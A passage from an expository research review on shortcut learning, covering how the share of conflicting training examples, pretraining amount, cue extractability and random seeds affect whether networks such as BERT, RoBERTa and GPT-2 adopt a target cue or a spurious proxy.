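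At the other end of the range, a network can fail to use a target that it is able to learn. BERT and T5 reached over 99% accuracy on every target when trained on it alone, but they still followed the proxy on some pairs until the dose was large. Lovering and colleagues describe this as one cue hiding another, and conclude that fine-tuning may not have the intended effect unless pretraining has already made the target easy enough to extract.

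T5 generally needed higher doses than the other pretrained networks. Lovering and colleagues suspect that this reflects their set-up more than T5 itself. T5 learned to answer in text during pretraining, but they had trouble training it that way, so they put a linear classifier on top. They warn against concluding that BERT needs less evidence than T5. If they are right, the dose depends partly on the experimenter's choice of output layer, not only on the cues.

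### Whether extractability causes the difference

Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown a causal relationship, because they measured extractability but did not vary it. Some other property of the sentences could make a target both quick to learn and likely to be preferred. They suggest first training a network on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make syntactic cues easier to extract, and then checking whether the network adopts them more readily.

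Other evidence linking extractability to behavior is also mostly correlational. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of document-retrieval networks, cites a 2022 finding that the extractability of gender in language models predicts how much gender bias they show when identifying whom a pronoun refers to or classifying biographies.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) comes closer to the missing experiment, though in a different setting. It trains networks on made-up languages and tests whether what they learn in one language carries over to another. The language of a text acts somewhat like a proxy cue, since a network that relies on it heavily will keep what it learns in each language separate. Two sets of networks read the same examples one character at a time. In one set, both languages used lowercase letters, so a network had to read many characters to recognize the language. In the other,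 one language was in uppercase, so a single letter was enough.

Among networks with the same share of parallel data, meaning content that appears in both languages, more carried over when the language was harder to recognize. Parallel data makes the language less informative, so it plays a similar role to conflicting examples. Making the proxy harder to extract thus reduced its influence at a fixed dose, which supports a causal reading for the proxy's side of the ratio. The experiment did not vary how easy the target is to extract, and it measured accuracy instead of a threshold dose.

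### Rewards instead of labels

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for the text it wrote and trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each change to the policy small.

Each prompt is the beginning of a movie review with a short prefix that carries the cues. GPT-2 continues it for 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a separate network scores how positive the text is. Positive text gets a high reward when the prompt contains the target cue, and negative text does when it doesn't. GPT-2 tends to write positive text, so Cruz and colleagues started from a version already trained on movie reviews that no longer had this bias. The training set has 24,576 prompts. As before, it has equal numbers of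 "both" and "neither" prompts, a varying share of proxy-only prompts, and no target-only prompts.

In the rating task, for example, the target is a high rating out of ten and the proxy is the word "review" after the rating. "8/10 review:" has both cues and "3/10:" has neither. "3/10 review:" has only the proxy, so GPT-2 should continue it with negative text.

| Target cue | Proxy cue | Relative extractability | Dose needed for high reward on proxy-only prompts |
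|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opens with a hyphen | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "film" instead of "movie" | Opens with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after the hash sign if both are present | Hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, before the hash sign if both are present | Hash sign | 1.58 | none |
| Opens with a hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

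The dose needed rises from 0% to 50% as the target gets harder to extract, as in the grammar tasks. With no proxy-only prompts, the average reward on the two conflicting kinds of prompt also rose with relative extractability.

All three nonzero doses are weaker evidence than they look. The order of the 1% and 5% tasks depends on the difference between 0.65 and 0.57, and each figure has a standard deviation of 0.05 over five runs of the measurement. The 50% figure has a more serious problem. In the number-of-spaces task, which Cruz and colleagues designed to be nearly impossible to learn, the reward on "both" prompts fell sharply at high doses. They attribute this to GPT-2 learning to write negative text after every prompt.

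The make-up of the training set shows why always writing negative text would get high reward. At a dose of 50%, half the prompts are proxy-only, a quarter are "neither" and a quarter are "both". Only the "both" prompts call for positive text, so this policy does well on three quarters of the training set without using either cue, while following the proxy would do well on only half. The high reward on proxy-only prompts therefore shows that GPT-2 had dropped the proxy, but not that it had found the target. If the criterion also required good results on "both" prompts, as the F-score does in the grammar tasks, this pair might have no threshold at any tested dose. Cruz and colleagues note that error on "both" examples also rose at high doses in the supervised experiments, but by much less. They suggest that reinforcement learning is less likely to reach the best policy.

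### Target-only prompts and discarded runs

These experiments, unlike the grammar tasks, also tested target-only prompts, with mixed results. In the rating task, a higher dose of proxy-only prompts also raised the reward on target-only prompts, so GPT-2 seems to have learned that the rating matters by itself. In the task where the target is an opening hyphen, GPT-2 did well on target-only prompts even at a dose of zero. In most of the other tasks, more proxy-only prompts did not reliably help.

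Cruz and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. GPT-2 may have treated "both", "neither" and proxy-only prompts as three separate cases, with no rule for a fourth, or it may have picked up an unintended cue. This may not have happened in the rating task because its cues are particular tokens in fixed positions in every prompt. The LSTM failed similarly on number sequences. It stopped treating the proxy as sufficient for a yes, but still answered yes only when the proxy was present.

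Cruz and colleagues also discarded the runs in which GPT-2 did not earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, because they took this to mean that training had not converged. They argue that developers would do the same, since nobody deploys a fine-tuned model that is worse than the original. But "neither" prompts call for negative text, so this filter removes a run in which GPT-2 always writes positive text and keeps one in which it always writes negative text. They do not report how many runs they removed.

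A smaller experiment used reinforcement learning to train a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, on strings of digits. The network had 15 million parameters and no pretraining. It reads ten digits and writes five more, earning reward for an increasing sequence if the target is present and for a decreasing one if it is absent. The proxy and the four targets are the same as in the earlier number sequences. When the target was "contains 1", with a relative extractability of 1.01, the reward passed 0.9 at a dose of 10%. "First equals last", at 0.29, needed a much higher dose. The targets fall in the same order as in the supervised results, but the LSTM trained on labels needed only 0.1% for "contains 1", a hundredth of the dose at a similar relative extractability. The network, the vocabulary and the criterion all differ between these experiments, so reinforcement learning may not be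 the reason for the gap.

Cruz and colleagues found similar patterns when they rewarded GPT-2 according to the toxicity of its text and when they used GPT-2 large for the sentiment tasks. Their hardware could not compute description lengths for GPT-2 large, so they used those of the smaller GPT-2, which assumes that the same cues are easy for both models to learn.

### Larger and newer networks

All of these results come from networks that are small and old by current standards. The BERT and T5 versions in the grammar tasks have roughly 110 million and 220 million parameters, and GPT-2 large has 774 million. No one appears to have published a replication of the correlation between threshold dose and relative extractability on a large, recent language model. Research on BERT itself continues. For example, *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux,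 2025) traces how syntactic shortcuts emerge in BERT.

Size alone does not seem to remove the problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters at two levels of spurious correlation, 10% and 90%. On one instruction-following task at the 90% level, the largest model was more accurate than the smallest under one of three training methods (0.382 against 0.358) and less accurate under the other two (0.314 against 0.338, and 0.416 against 0.450). Two levels are too few to locate a threshold, and these comparisons do not address how easy the cues are to extract.

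The closest later test is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Measuring Spurious Correlations with Feature Strength*. It gives each cue a "feature strength", a number that predicts which cue a classifier will follow when the training data do not separate them. The numbers depend on the training method. Strengths from probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, correlated only weakly with strengths from fine-tuning. A probe on a large model may therefore be a poor guide to the dose that fine-tuning would need. Measuring description length by fine-tuning the whole network, as in the grammar tasks, is safer but takes much more compute on a model with billions of parameters.

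## RoBERTa: more pretraining lowers the dose

The five networks in the grammar tasks differed in design, size and pretraining, so the experiment could not separate these effects on the dose. To study pretraining, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained copies of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Copies with more pretraining generally needed fewer conflicting examples.

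### Twenty tasks from nine cues

The tasks come from Warstadt and colleagues' Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). Its four target cues concern grammar, while its five proxy cues are "surface" properties, which a simple program could check without knowing English.

| Cue | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Target: irregular past verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Target: contains an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
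| Target: control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Target: main verb in "-ing" form | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| Proxy: first word is "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Proxy: longer than a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Proxy: contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
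| Proxy: "the" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Proxy: title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

(In the control construction, Sue is the one who is eager. In "Sue is likely to sleep", it is the sleeping that is likely.)

Pairing each target with each proxy gives 20 tasks, each with 10,000 training sentences. At a dose of zero, every sentence has either both cues or neither. Warstadt and colleagues also tried replacing 0.1, 0.3 or 1% of the sentences (10, 30 or 100) with conflicting ones. Even at 1%, a network that followed the proxy would label 99% of the training sentences correctly.

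MSGS has both kinds of conflicting sentence, target-only and proxy-only, in training and in the test. A network could score well on the grammar tasks by answering yes only when both cues were present, but on MSGS that rule gives the wrong answer for every target-only sentence.

The test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences. In one task, a training sentence is "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase", and a test sentence is "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children". Where a cue depends on particular words, those words differ too, so a network that has memorized "slept" still has to recognize irregular past verbs that were not in the fine-tuning data.

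### The linguistic bias score and the control tasks

Warstadt and colleagues score each network on conflicting test sentences only. Their *linguistic bias score* is the Matthews correlation between the network's answers and the correct labels:

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here *TP* and *TN* count the correct yes and no answers, and *FP* and *FN* count the wrong ones. If the two labels are equally common and the network is equally accurate on both, the score is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the accuracy. A network that always follows the target scores 1, and one that always follows the proxy gets every sentence wrong and scores −1. A score near 0 is harder to interpret, because a network could get it by guessing or by following each cue on half of the sentences.

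A low score is weak evidence about a network's preference if the network cannot detect the target. Warstadt and colleagues checked for this with nine control tasks, one for each cue, in which no second cue predicts the labels. If a network scored below 0.7 on a control task (equivalent to 85% accuracy under the same assumptions), they left out its results for every task with that cue.

Most networks scored nearly perfectly on the controls, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on the controls for the adjective and the control construction. Warstadt and colleagues had already dropped several other cues, including whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, which only RoBERTa-base could learn.

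### Thresholds by amount of pretraining

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 10 or 25 models with different settings on each of the four smaller amounts of text, and kept three per amount that predicted held-out text well. Adding RoBERTa-base gave them 13 models. They fine-tuned each one at three learning rates on every task and dose, for a total of 3,471 runs including the controls.

| Words of pretraining | Models | Dose at which the target overtakes the proxy | Conflicting sentences in 10,000 |
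|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | not by 1% | more than 100, if any number is enough |
| 10 million | 3 | between 0.3 and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 3 | between 0.3 and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 3 | between 0.1 and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| about 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | 1 | already partway at 0% | 0 to 10 |

RoBERTa-base was the only model with any consistent tendency to follow the target at a dose of zero, and even it followed the proxy much of the time. (Its range in the last column is approximate, since the dose it needs varies from task to task.)

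Warstadt and colleagues read these transitions off the distribution of scores over all tasks and did not set a score that a model had to reach, so the transitions are not strict thresholds. The tested doses are also far apart. Going from 100 million to 1 billion words of pretraining may have cut the dose needed by a factor of ten or by hardly anything, and the experiment cannot show whether the 10-million-word and 100-million-word models differ.

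The control filter also makes the rows slightly unequal, because it removes more results for the models with the least pretraining. These models could barely detect the targets in the removed results, so including those results would probably have widened the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

Model size is not the main explanation, because the models pretrained on 10 million words or more all have the same 125 million parameters as RoBERTa-base, though the 1-million-word models have only 45 million. The kind of text is harder to rule out. RoBERTa-base's pretraining data included news, web pages and stories as well as the encyclopedia articles and books used for the other models, so variety may have helped along with quantity.

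### Ten examples or a hundred

Warstadt and colleagues single out one task as typical, in which the target is an irregular past verb and the proxy is title case. With shortened sentences, its four cells look like this:

| Sentence | Cell | Correct answer | Title-case rule | Verb rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cats Slept. | both | yes | yes | yes |
| The cats meow. | neither | no | no | no |
| The cats slept. | target only | yes | **no** | yes |
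| The Cats Meow. | proxy only | no | **yes** | no |

With 10 conflicting sentences among 10,000, the title-case rule is right 99.9% of the time in training. RoBERTa-base still adopted the verb rule at this dose. Training made five passes through the data, so those 10 sentences appeared 50 times among 50,000. If the model had memorized them as exceptions and kept the title-case rule for everything else, it would have failed the test, which uses new verbs and templates.

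The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words adopted the verb rule reliably only with 100 conflicting sentences, and 30 were not enough. For RoBERTa-base, 10 were enough, so the true difference is at least a factor of three. However, this comparison is based on few runs. Because there is only one RoBERTa-base, it has three runs at each dose, while each of the other amounts of pretraining has nine.

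The 1-million-word models eventually stopped following title case but never adopted the verb rule. The LSTM trained on number sequences also dropped the proxy without learning the target, but its training data had no target-only examples. The RoBERTa models' training data did include them, so the failure seems to come more from the network or from the small number of such sentences.

### Sentence length is easy to give up, title case is not

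The dose depends on the proxy as well as on the pretraining. When the proxy was sentence length, most models followed the target even with no conflicting examples. Title case was the hardest proxy to displace, and the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" were in between. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually ignored the presence of "the" at a dose of zero, even though that cue predicted every training label.

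Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, found a similar pattern in other networks. They ran the 20 tasks at a dose of zero with five random seeds and four learning rates. The table gives average bias scores for BERT-base, which was pretrained on over 3 billion words, and for a network of similar size that they pretrained on about 400 million words of Wikipedia.

| Proxy cue | BERT-base | Samuel and colleagues' network |
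|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Contains "the" | 0.28 | −0.63 |
| "The" before "a" | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| First word is "the" | −0.55 | −0.95 |
| Title case | −0.95 | −1.00 |

More pretraining goes with a higher score for every proxy except length, though the two networks also differ in design. For BERT, the choice of proxy matters more than anything else in the table. BERT's average score over the five proxies is −0.10, a slight lean toward surface cues, but without title case it would be 0.11. So whether BERT appears to have a linguistic bias depends on which proxies the dataset includes.

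Samuel and colleagues also report that length is generally the hardest surface cue to detect. This fits the link between extractability and dose in the grammar tasks. A network has to count words to use length, whereas title case is visible on nearly every word.

### Detecting a cue and preferring it

The models with 100 million words passed most of the control tasks, so they could detect irregular verbs, adjectives and the other targets when no proxy was present. When a proxy was also available, they still followed it until the dose approached 1%. RoBERTa-base could detect the same cues but often needed no conflicting examples, or only ten, to follow the target. The dose therefore depends both on whether the network can detect the target and on its learned preference between the two cues when both fit the labels.

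Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to represent many grammatical cues from a few million words of pretraining, but a preference for using them appears only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

The control tasks measure only final accuracy, and Warstadt and colleagues did not measure description lengths, so part of what they call preference may be that more pretraining makes the grammatical cues faster to learn. Either way, the dose needed with the same 10,000 sentences depends on the network's pretraining, which makes it hard to use the dose as a measure of the cue.

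Pretraining can also reverse a preference in image recognition. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained a standard image network to tell dogs from cats in photographs where the animal's color also predicted the label. Without pretraining, the network relied mostly on color, but after pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, it relied mostly on species. ImageNet includes dogs and cats, however, so pretraining taught the target feature directly. The result therefore cannot separate the network's ability to detect that feature from its preference for using it, as MSGS tries to do.

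A network can switch to the target without losing the proxy. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), small two-layer networks kept the proxy after learning the target and used separate groups of units for each. The paper also proves, for one simple proxy and one more complex target, that an easier proxy delays learning the target. If larger networks behave similarly, conflicting examples may change how much weight a network gives each cue without removing either.

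On real data, pretrained networks still depend on conflicting examples, as Tu and colleagues found for entailment. Entailment draws on grammar, meaning and world knowledge together, and Warstadt and colleagues suggest that networks need more pretraining to prefer such a high-level cue than to prefer the simple grammatical cues in MSGS.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Warstadt and colleagues call their conflicting sentences "inoculating" data, after Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. The original method was a way to find out why a network fails on a challenge set, a test built to expose its weaknesses. The experimenter trains the network on the ordinary data, continues training on a small number of examples from the challenge set, and then tests it on both. There are three main outcomes:

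1. The network now does well on both tests. Its original training data probably lacked variety.
2. Neither score changes. The network itself probably cannot handle this kind of example.
3. The score on the ordinary test falls. The two datasets may conflict in some way, or the network may have picked up a quirk of the challenge set.

Liu and colleagues found all three outcomes with networks for natural language inference. Two of their challenge sets add a phrase to each hypothesis, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". For a network called ESIM, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap on each set. That is less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI. Misspelled words led to the second outcome, with little improvement at any number of examples tested.

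A set of problems about numbers gave the third. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. It had probably not learned arithmetic, because three simple rules are enough to score above 80% on those problems. For instance, "neutral" is the correct label for 95% of the hypotheses with "more than" or "less than". Needing few examples can therefore mean that a network has swapped one proxy for another. The new templates and words in the MSGS test are meant to detect such swaps.

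Counts from the two methods are not directly comparable because Liu and colleagues trained the network on challenge examples alone after the main training, while Warstadt and colleagues mixed them in from the start of fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a different technique, despite the similar name. It puts an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior into the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards, without adding any conflicting examples.

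### Later results on MSGS

Later researchers have mostly used MSGS at a dose of zero. The largest comparison comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to pretrain language models on no more than 100 million words. Its first round, in 2023, included part of MSGS as a surprise test. According to *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), this part has three of the targets and two of the proxies (the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a"), for six ambiguous tasks and five controls. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report these average scores on the six ambiguous tasks:

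| Model | Pretraining text | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | −0.37 |
| OPT-125M, a baseline | 100 million words | −0.39 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 |

(The challenge's headline MSGS scores are higher, at 0.26 for Llama 2, presumably because they average in the control tasks.)

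Llama 2 had far more pretraining than RoBERTa-base and still leaned toward the proxies. Its scores on single tasks range from 0.93 to −0.96, so all that text did not give it a general preference for grammar. ELC-BERT and Contextualizer leaned toward the targets after training on a tiny fraction as much text. ELC-BERT changes the design so that each layer weights the output of each earlier layer separately, and Contextualizer changes the order of the training text. The amount of pretraining is only one influence on the preference, and perhaps not the strongest when designs differ.

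The scores are unstable, though. Charpentier and Samuel (2023) evaluated their own ELC-BERT in *Not all layers are equally as important* and got an average of −0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.5. That average was still above the −0.42 of the model they built it from and the −0.66 of a RoBERTa trained on the same 100 million words. RoBERTa-base also scored −0.95 in the challenge when the target was the main verb and the proxy was the presence of "the", although it had usually ignored that proxy in 2020. The challenge used a filtered set of sentences and its own fine-tuning settings, and either could have caused the difference.

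The BabyLM organizers have since moved to other tests. MSGS is not among the evaluation tasks described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) or the 2026 tasks listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). The 2020 experiment therefore remains the main evidence on how the dose in these tasks changes with pretraining, and its largest model has 125 million parameters.

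## Question formation: the same dose, different outcomes across random seeds

Warstadt and colleagues ran each combination of task, dose and amount of pretraining at most nine times, too few to show how much the outcome depends on chance. For a task called question formation, researchers have trained 50 to 80 networks that differ only in their random seeds, which here also set the starting parameters. At some doses, some of the networks adopt the target cue and the rest adopt the proxy.

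### Two ways to form a question

The network has to turn a statement such as "My unicorn does move" into the question "Does my unicorn move?" by moving an auxiliary verb (do, does, don't or doesn't) to the front. The target cue is the rule English speakers follow, which is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Linguists call this rule *hierarchical* because it depends on how clauses nest. The proxy is a *linear* rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first.

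| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |

The first statement is *right-branching*, with the extra clause at the end. Its main auxiliary is also its first auxiliary, so it is ambiguous. The second is *center-embedded*, with the extra clause between the subject and its verb, so the two rules give different answers. The usual training set has 50,000 questions, all ambiguous. The test uses only conflicting questions and usually checks the first word of the answer. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that guesses among the four auxiliaries scores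 about 25%.

### Evidence from sentences that are not questions

The training set also contains 50,000 statements that the network only has to copy. These can be center-embedded without showing the network how to form a question. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) kept the questions fixed and varied the mix of center-embedded and right-branching statements, training small transformers from scratch with 50 seeds for each mix.

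The dose here is indirect because no training example shows the linear rule giving a wrong answer. The network copies the center-embedded statements, and neither rule applies to copying. These statements can still favor the hierarchical rule because the network learns to predict every word, including those in the statement itself. In "My unicorn who the dogs do see does move", the second auxiliary has to match "unicorn" rather than the nearer noun "dogs". A network that tracks which noun belongs to which verb predicts such sentences better, and it can use the same ability to find the main auxiliary in a question.

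| Copied statements | Result on conflicting questions |
|---|---|
| None | No run learned the hierarchical rule |
| 100% right-branching | About 25%, the same as guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | Consistently 0% |
| 10% right-branching, 90% center-embedded | Stable runs split between 0% and 100% |
| 1% right-branching, 99% center-embedded | Hierarchical rule clearly less likely than with none |
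| 100% center-embedded | Strong tendency toward the hierarchical rule |

The rows near the top are in an unexpected order. One percent of the statements is 500 sentences, or 0.5% of the whole training set. When Qin and colleagues removed those 500 center-embedded sentences, accuracy on conflicting questions rose from 0% to about 25%, even though the training data now had less evidence for the hierarchical rule. Accuracy rose because the networks stopped applying any consistent rule to center-embedded sentences, which they had never seen, not because they had moved toward the hierarchical rule. To score 0%, a network must pick the wrong auxiliary every time, which apparently requires some exposure to these sentences.

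Qin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. In right-branching statements, the main auxiliary always follows the subject noun directly, so a network can fit them without forming a rule that extends to other structures. They tested this by varying the number of distinct syntax trees among the center-embedded statements while holding the number of sentences constant. (Two sentences have the same tree if they differ only in their words.) With very few trees, training was fairly stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures similar to those they had seen. With an intermediate number, training became unstable, and with many trees most runs settled on a general rule. The same pattern appeared in the 99-to-1 mix when they varied only the trees in the 1%, except that the rule was linear. A dose given as a share of sentences is therefore incomplete, because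 500 sentences with the same structure can have a different effect from 500 with varied structures.

Results vary more gradually in a second task, in which the network converts a sentence from past to present tense. It can make the verb agree with the subject (the target) or with the most recent noun (the proxy). "The keys to the cabinets are here" is ambiguous, and "The keys to the cabinet are here" is conflicting. Both center-embedded and right-branching sentences can be ambiguous in this task, so copied statements are unnecessary. When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most runs scored below chance on conflicting right-branching sentences. At 50%, most runs succeeded on both kinds. The center-embedded sentences therefore changed how the networks treated right-branching ones, even though every training example was ambiguous.

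### Runs that settle and runs that swing

All of these networks answered ordinary, ambiguous questions perfectly. On conflicting questions, some runs settled and others kept swinging between high and low accuracy until training ended. Qin and colleagues measured this with *total variation*, the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left| \text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1} \right|$$

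Each network was tested about 150 times, once every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps. A run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points, while one that moves up or down by 30 points at each checkpoint has a total variation of 30.

Stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mix of training data. The mix affected how many runs became stable and which rule they learned. Unstable runs were more common in mixed data than in data dominated by one kind of statement, which Qin and colleagues attribute to competition between the rules. An unstable run's final score depends partly on when training stops.

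Stopping time matters for stable runs too. On the original training set, which contains both kinds of statement, every run scored 0% on conflicting questions when its training loss leveled off. Many scores later rose, some to 100%. An experimenter who stopped once the network had learned the training data would have concluded that this dose never works.

### What an average hides

In *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 networks for each setting of the question task. When center-embedded sentences made up 10% of the copied statements, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%. Individual runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%, so at least about four in five must have scored in the higher range, while the rest learned nothing of the hierarchical rule from the same data.

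This average is higher than the earlier study might suggest, since even 1% of right-branching statements made the hierarchical rule less likely there. Differences in training may explain the gap. But in both studies, networks followed the linear rule when nearly all the statements were right-branching.

An average over such runs can rise smoothly even if no single run does. Here is an invented example with 80 runs per dose, each of which ends at exactly 0% or 100%:

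| Center-embedded share | Runs at 0% | Runs at 100% | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 60 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| 5% | 36 | 44 | 55% | 100% |
| 7% | 20 | 60 | 75% | 100% |
| 10% | 4 | 76 | 95% | 100% |

The average suggests that networks gradually get better at forming questions, while the median suggests a sudden change between 3% and 5%. What actually changes is the probability that a run ends up with the hierarchical rule. The threshold dose could be 3% (at least one run succeeds), 5% (most runs do) or 10% (the average reaches 95%). At 3%, the average is also the same as for guessing, although a quarter of the networks form every question correctly. (The 25% that Qin and colleagues found without center-embedded statements was a median, so it did not come from a mixture like this one.)

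With few seeds, the measured threshold depends partly on chance. If 80% of runs succeed at some dose, three runs will all succeed only 51% of the time. The grammar tasks and the tests of RoBERTa-base had three runs at each dose. If outcomes in those experiments also have two peaks, some of the apparently sharp transitions may reflect which runs happened to succeed.

Zhao and colleagues also found that runs fell into two groups in a larger language model. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most of the 20 runs scored near 0% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. With 10%, some runs still could not use the answer format, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run beat guessing, and a model three times as large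 did so at 10%. The questions were ordinary examples of the task, not conflicting ones, but the results show that the share of one kind of data can change the odds of success in a pretrained network too.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found the same split among 79 transformers trained on question formation. They also trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. A network can do this by counting the opening and closing parentheses or by checking that they nest properly. Both rules fit the training data, and most networks ended up in a counting group or a nesting group. On strings where the two rules disagree, a small third group went by the first symbol alone, although this rule would have failed on the training data. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks learned it more often than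 three-layer ones. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, favored nesting in two-layer networks and counting in the others. If networks adopt the simplest rule available, then the simplest rule must differ between networks.

Li and colleagues also examined the parentheses networks' attention patterns (how a transformer weighs earlier symbols) on ordinary inputs. They could usually tell from these patterns which networks would follow the nesting rule. A method like this could help sort a mixed group of runs without testing them on conflicting examples.

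### Ten thousand direct examples

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the question task's original 100,000, a dose of about 9%. The networks reached perfect accuracy on conflicting questions after a few thousand steps and stayed there. When the added examples fit only the linear rule instead, accuracy leveled off at 0%. With no added examples, accuracy averaged about 75% over five seeds, and only some runs reached 100%.

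Direct evidence at this dose removes the variation between seeds, in either direction. The threshold is probably far below 9%, but Ahuja and colleagues tested no smaller amount.

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the two rules inside the networks by *pruning*, which here means switching off some of the attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) and leaving all other parameters unchanged. Partway through training on ambiguous data, one network scored 30% on conflicting questions. With one subset of its heads left on, it scored 100%, and with another it scored 0% but still answered ordinary questions correctly. Pruning could still recover both rules throughout the rest of training. After training with the 10,000 hierarchical examples, they found no subset that followed the linear rule, even after trying 128 settings of the pruning method. In this case, conflicting examples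 seem to have kept the proxy rule from forming at all, rather than just reducing its influence. However, pruning whole heads is a coarse search. In networks with one head per layer, it found neither rule, although those networks scored about 70% on conflicting questions.

The training objective also matters. The networks described so far learned to predict every word of the statement and the question. Ahuja and colleagues also trained networks on the same data to produce only the output (the question or the copy), with a separate part of the network reading the statement. None of the five seeds reached 100%. These networks still had to copy center-embedded statements, but their training no longer included predicting the original statement.

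### Which grammar gives the shorter description

Many networks learn the hierarchical rule without direct evidence for it, which is puzzling because moving the first auxiliary looks simpler than working out which clause is the main one. Ahuja and colleagues suggest judging simplicity over the whole text. A network that predicts every word has to model all the sentences, and a hierarchical grammar may be the simpler way to do that.

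To test this, they wrote grammars by hand and compared how well each balances simplicity against fit. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a grammar *G* given data *D* is proportional to *p*(*G*) · *p*(*D* | *G*). Taking negative logarithms turns this into a total description length:

$$L(G, D) = -\log p(G) \;-\; \log p(D \mid G)$$

The first term is the description length of the grammar, which grows with the number of symbols and rules. The second is the description length of the data given that grammar, which is small if the grammar gives high probability to the sentences that occur. Both can be computed without a network, whereas the description lengths in the grammar tasks came from training a network on one cue.

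Ahuja and colleagues used a simpler task, in which the network predicts the verb in sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swims". They compared four grammars. In the hierarchical grammar the verb agrees with its subject, and in the linear grammar it agrees with the most recent noun. The third grammar lists every sentence type (a pattern such as determiner, singular noun, verb), and the fourth, a "one-state" grammar, lets any kind of word follow any other. The data contained either 120 or 12 sentence types, all ambiguous between the hierarchical and linear rules.

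| Grammar | 120 types: grammar + data | Total | 12 types: grammar + data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 + 639 | **1,006** | 169 + 34 | 203 |
| Linear | 619 + 616 | 1,235 | 190 + 30 | 220 |
| List of types | 4,567 + 574 | 5,141 | 281 + 30 | 311 |
| One-state | 58 + 2,297 | 2,355 | 51 + 121 | **172** |

(Lower is better, and bold marks the shortest total.) For 120 types, the hierarchical grammar has the shorter total because it needs only 38 rules, compared with 63 for the linear grammar. It can define a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object, while the linear grammar has to spell out the sequence in each place.

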